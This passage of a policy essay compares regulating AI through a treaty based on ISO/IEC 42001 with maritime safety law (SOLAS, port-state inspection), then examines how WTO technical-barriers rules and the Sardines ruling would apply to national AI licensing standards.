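Governments agreed the first SOLAS convention, which set technical rules for ships, in 1914, after the *Titanic* sank. They added a management code eight decades later because the technical rules had left a gap. The argument that ships needed better management was strong because rules already covered their hulls and lifeboats. A treaty built on ISO/IEC 42001 would reverse this order, starting with management requirements and leaving technical ones for later.

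A ship also changes slowly, so a five-year certificate makes sense for a vessel that sails for 25 years, but a developer may replace its model several times before such a certificate expires. Inspectors can find an unsafe ship and detain it in port, but if Larkfield publishes its model for download, withdrawing the certificate will not retrieve the copies. A trained model can be dangerous even before release, because someone might steal it, whereas a half-built ship threatens few people outside the yard.

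Shipowners have a strong interest in keeping a ship afloat because they lose it if it sinks, though insurance reduces their loss, whereas a developer whose model helps someone start an epidemic still has the model. Oil spills are a closer comparison because they mainly harm outsiders. Governments addressed spills by adding specific design rules, such as double hulls, rather than relying on management.

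Port inspection is one part of the shipping system that would transfer well to AI. Owners can register a ship in almost any country, and some choose one with lenient inspectors. Other countries therefore inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those that fail. Under an AI treaty, a country where Larkfield sold its model could run its own tests and suspend sales, even if Larkfield held a licence from a more lenient authority. This would not help if people could download the model from elsewhere, but it would discourage developers from seeking the easiest licence.

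### When trade law requires an international standard

Countries that prefer their own criteria to ISO/IEC 42001 may have to defend the choice under trade law. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, "as a basis" for their technical regulations if such standards exist or are nearly complete. Members may depart from a standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Legitimate objectives include national security and human health and safety.

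The duty applies only to mandatory rules about the characteristics of products or the related methods of producing them. A licence to begin a training run may therefore fall outside it. A licence to sell a model for download is more likely to fall within it. Access to a chatbot over the internet looks more like a service, which a different WTO agreement covers. Trade lawyers could dispute all three classifications, and no WTO ruling has settled the matter for AI models.

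In the leading case, Peru challenged an EU regulation that allowed preserved fish to be sold as "sardines" only if it came from one species common in European waters. Peru exported a different species, which an international food standard allowed sellers to market under names such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru in 2002. It held that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts. It also held that the duty to base regulations on international standards applied to the EU's rule even though that rule was older than the standard, so a country may have to reconsider its law when a new standard appears.

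The ruling also helps countries that want to depart from a standard. The Appellate Body put the burden on Peru to show that the standard was both effective (able to achieve the EU's aims) and appropriate (suited to them). Peru won because the evidence did not show that European shoppers would confuse the two kinds of fish if the label named the species' origin.

A complaint against a limit on Larkfield's filter would be much weaker. If a country required developers to run a management system based on 42001 and also allowed at most one filter failure in 10,000 attempts, the two rules would not conflict, because 42001 sets no limit on failures. If the country ignored 42001 altogether, it could cite Larkfield's release, which conforms to the standard but defeats the purpose of the law. The complaining government would have to show that 42001 alone would effectively protect the public from such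 a model.

Europe's choice to write EN 18286 raises a similar question, although harmonised standards are formally voluntary. A code of practice attached to the WTO agreement directs standards bodies to start from international standards where they exist, but lets them depart from those that give insufficient protection. The European drafters could argue that they followed the code by reusing clauses of 42001 and changing those that left too much to the provider's discretion.

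Trade law also favors regulations that follow international standards. Under Article 2.5, a technical regulation is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues one of the listed objectives and accords with the relevant international standard, though another government can try to rebut this. Under Article 5.4, members have a related duty to base their procedures for checking products on international guides, which gives a licensing authority some reason to use ISO and IEC's rules for laboratories and certifiers.

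The pressure would be greater if SC 42 published a numerical limit. Suppose a future ISO/IEC standard allowed one filter failure in 1,000 attempts, and a country insisted on one in 10,000. A filter that failed once in 5,000 attempts would then meet the standard but break the law. The country could reply that the agreement lets members choose the level of protection they consider appropriate, and that a limit ten times looser would not achieve it. That is a respectable argument, but officials would have to justify the stricter figure, which no government has to do while 42001 contains no figure.
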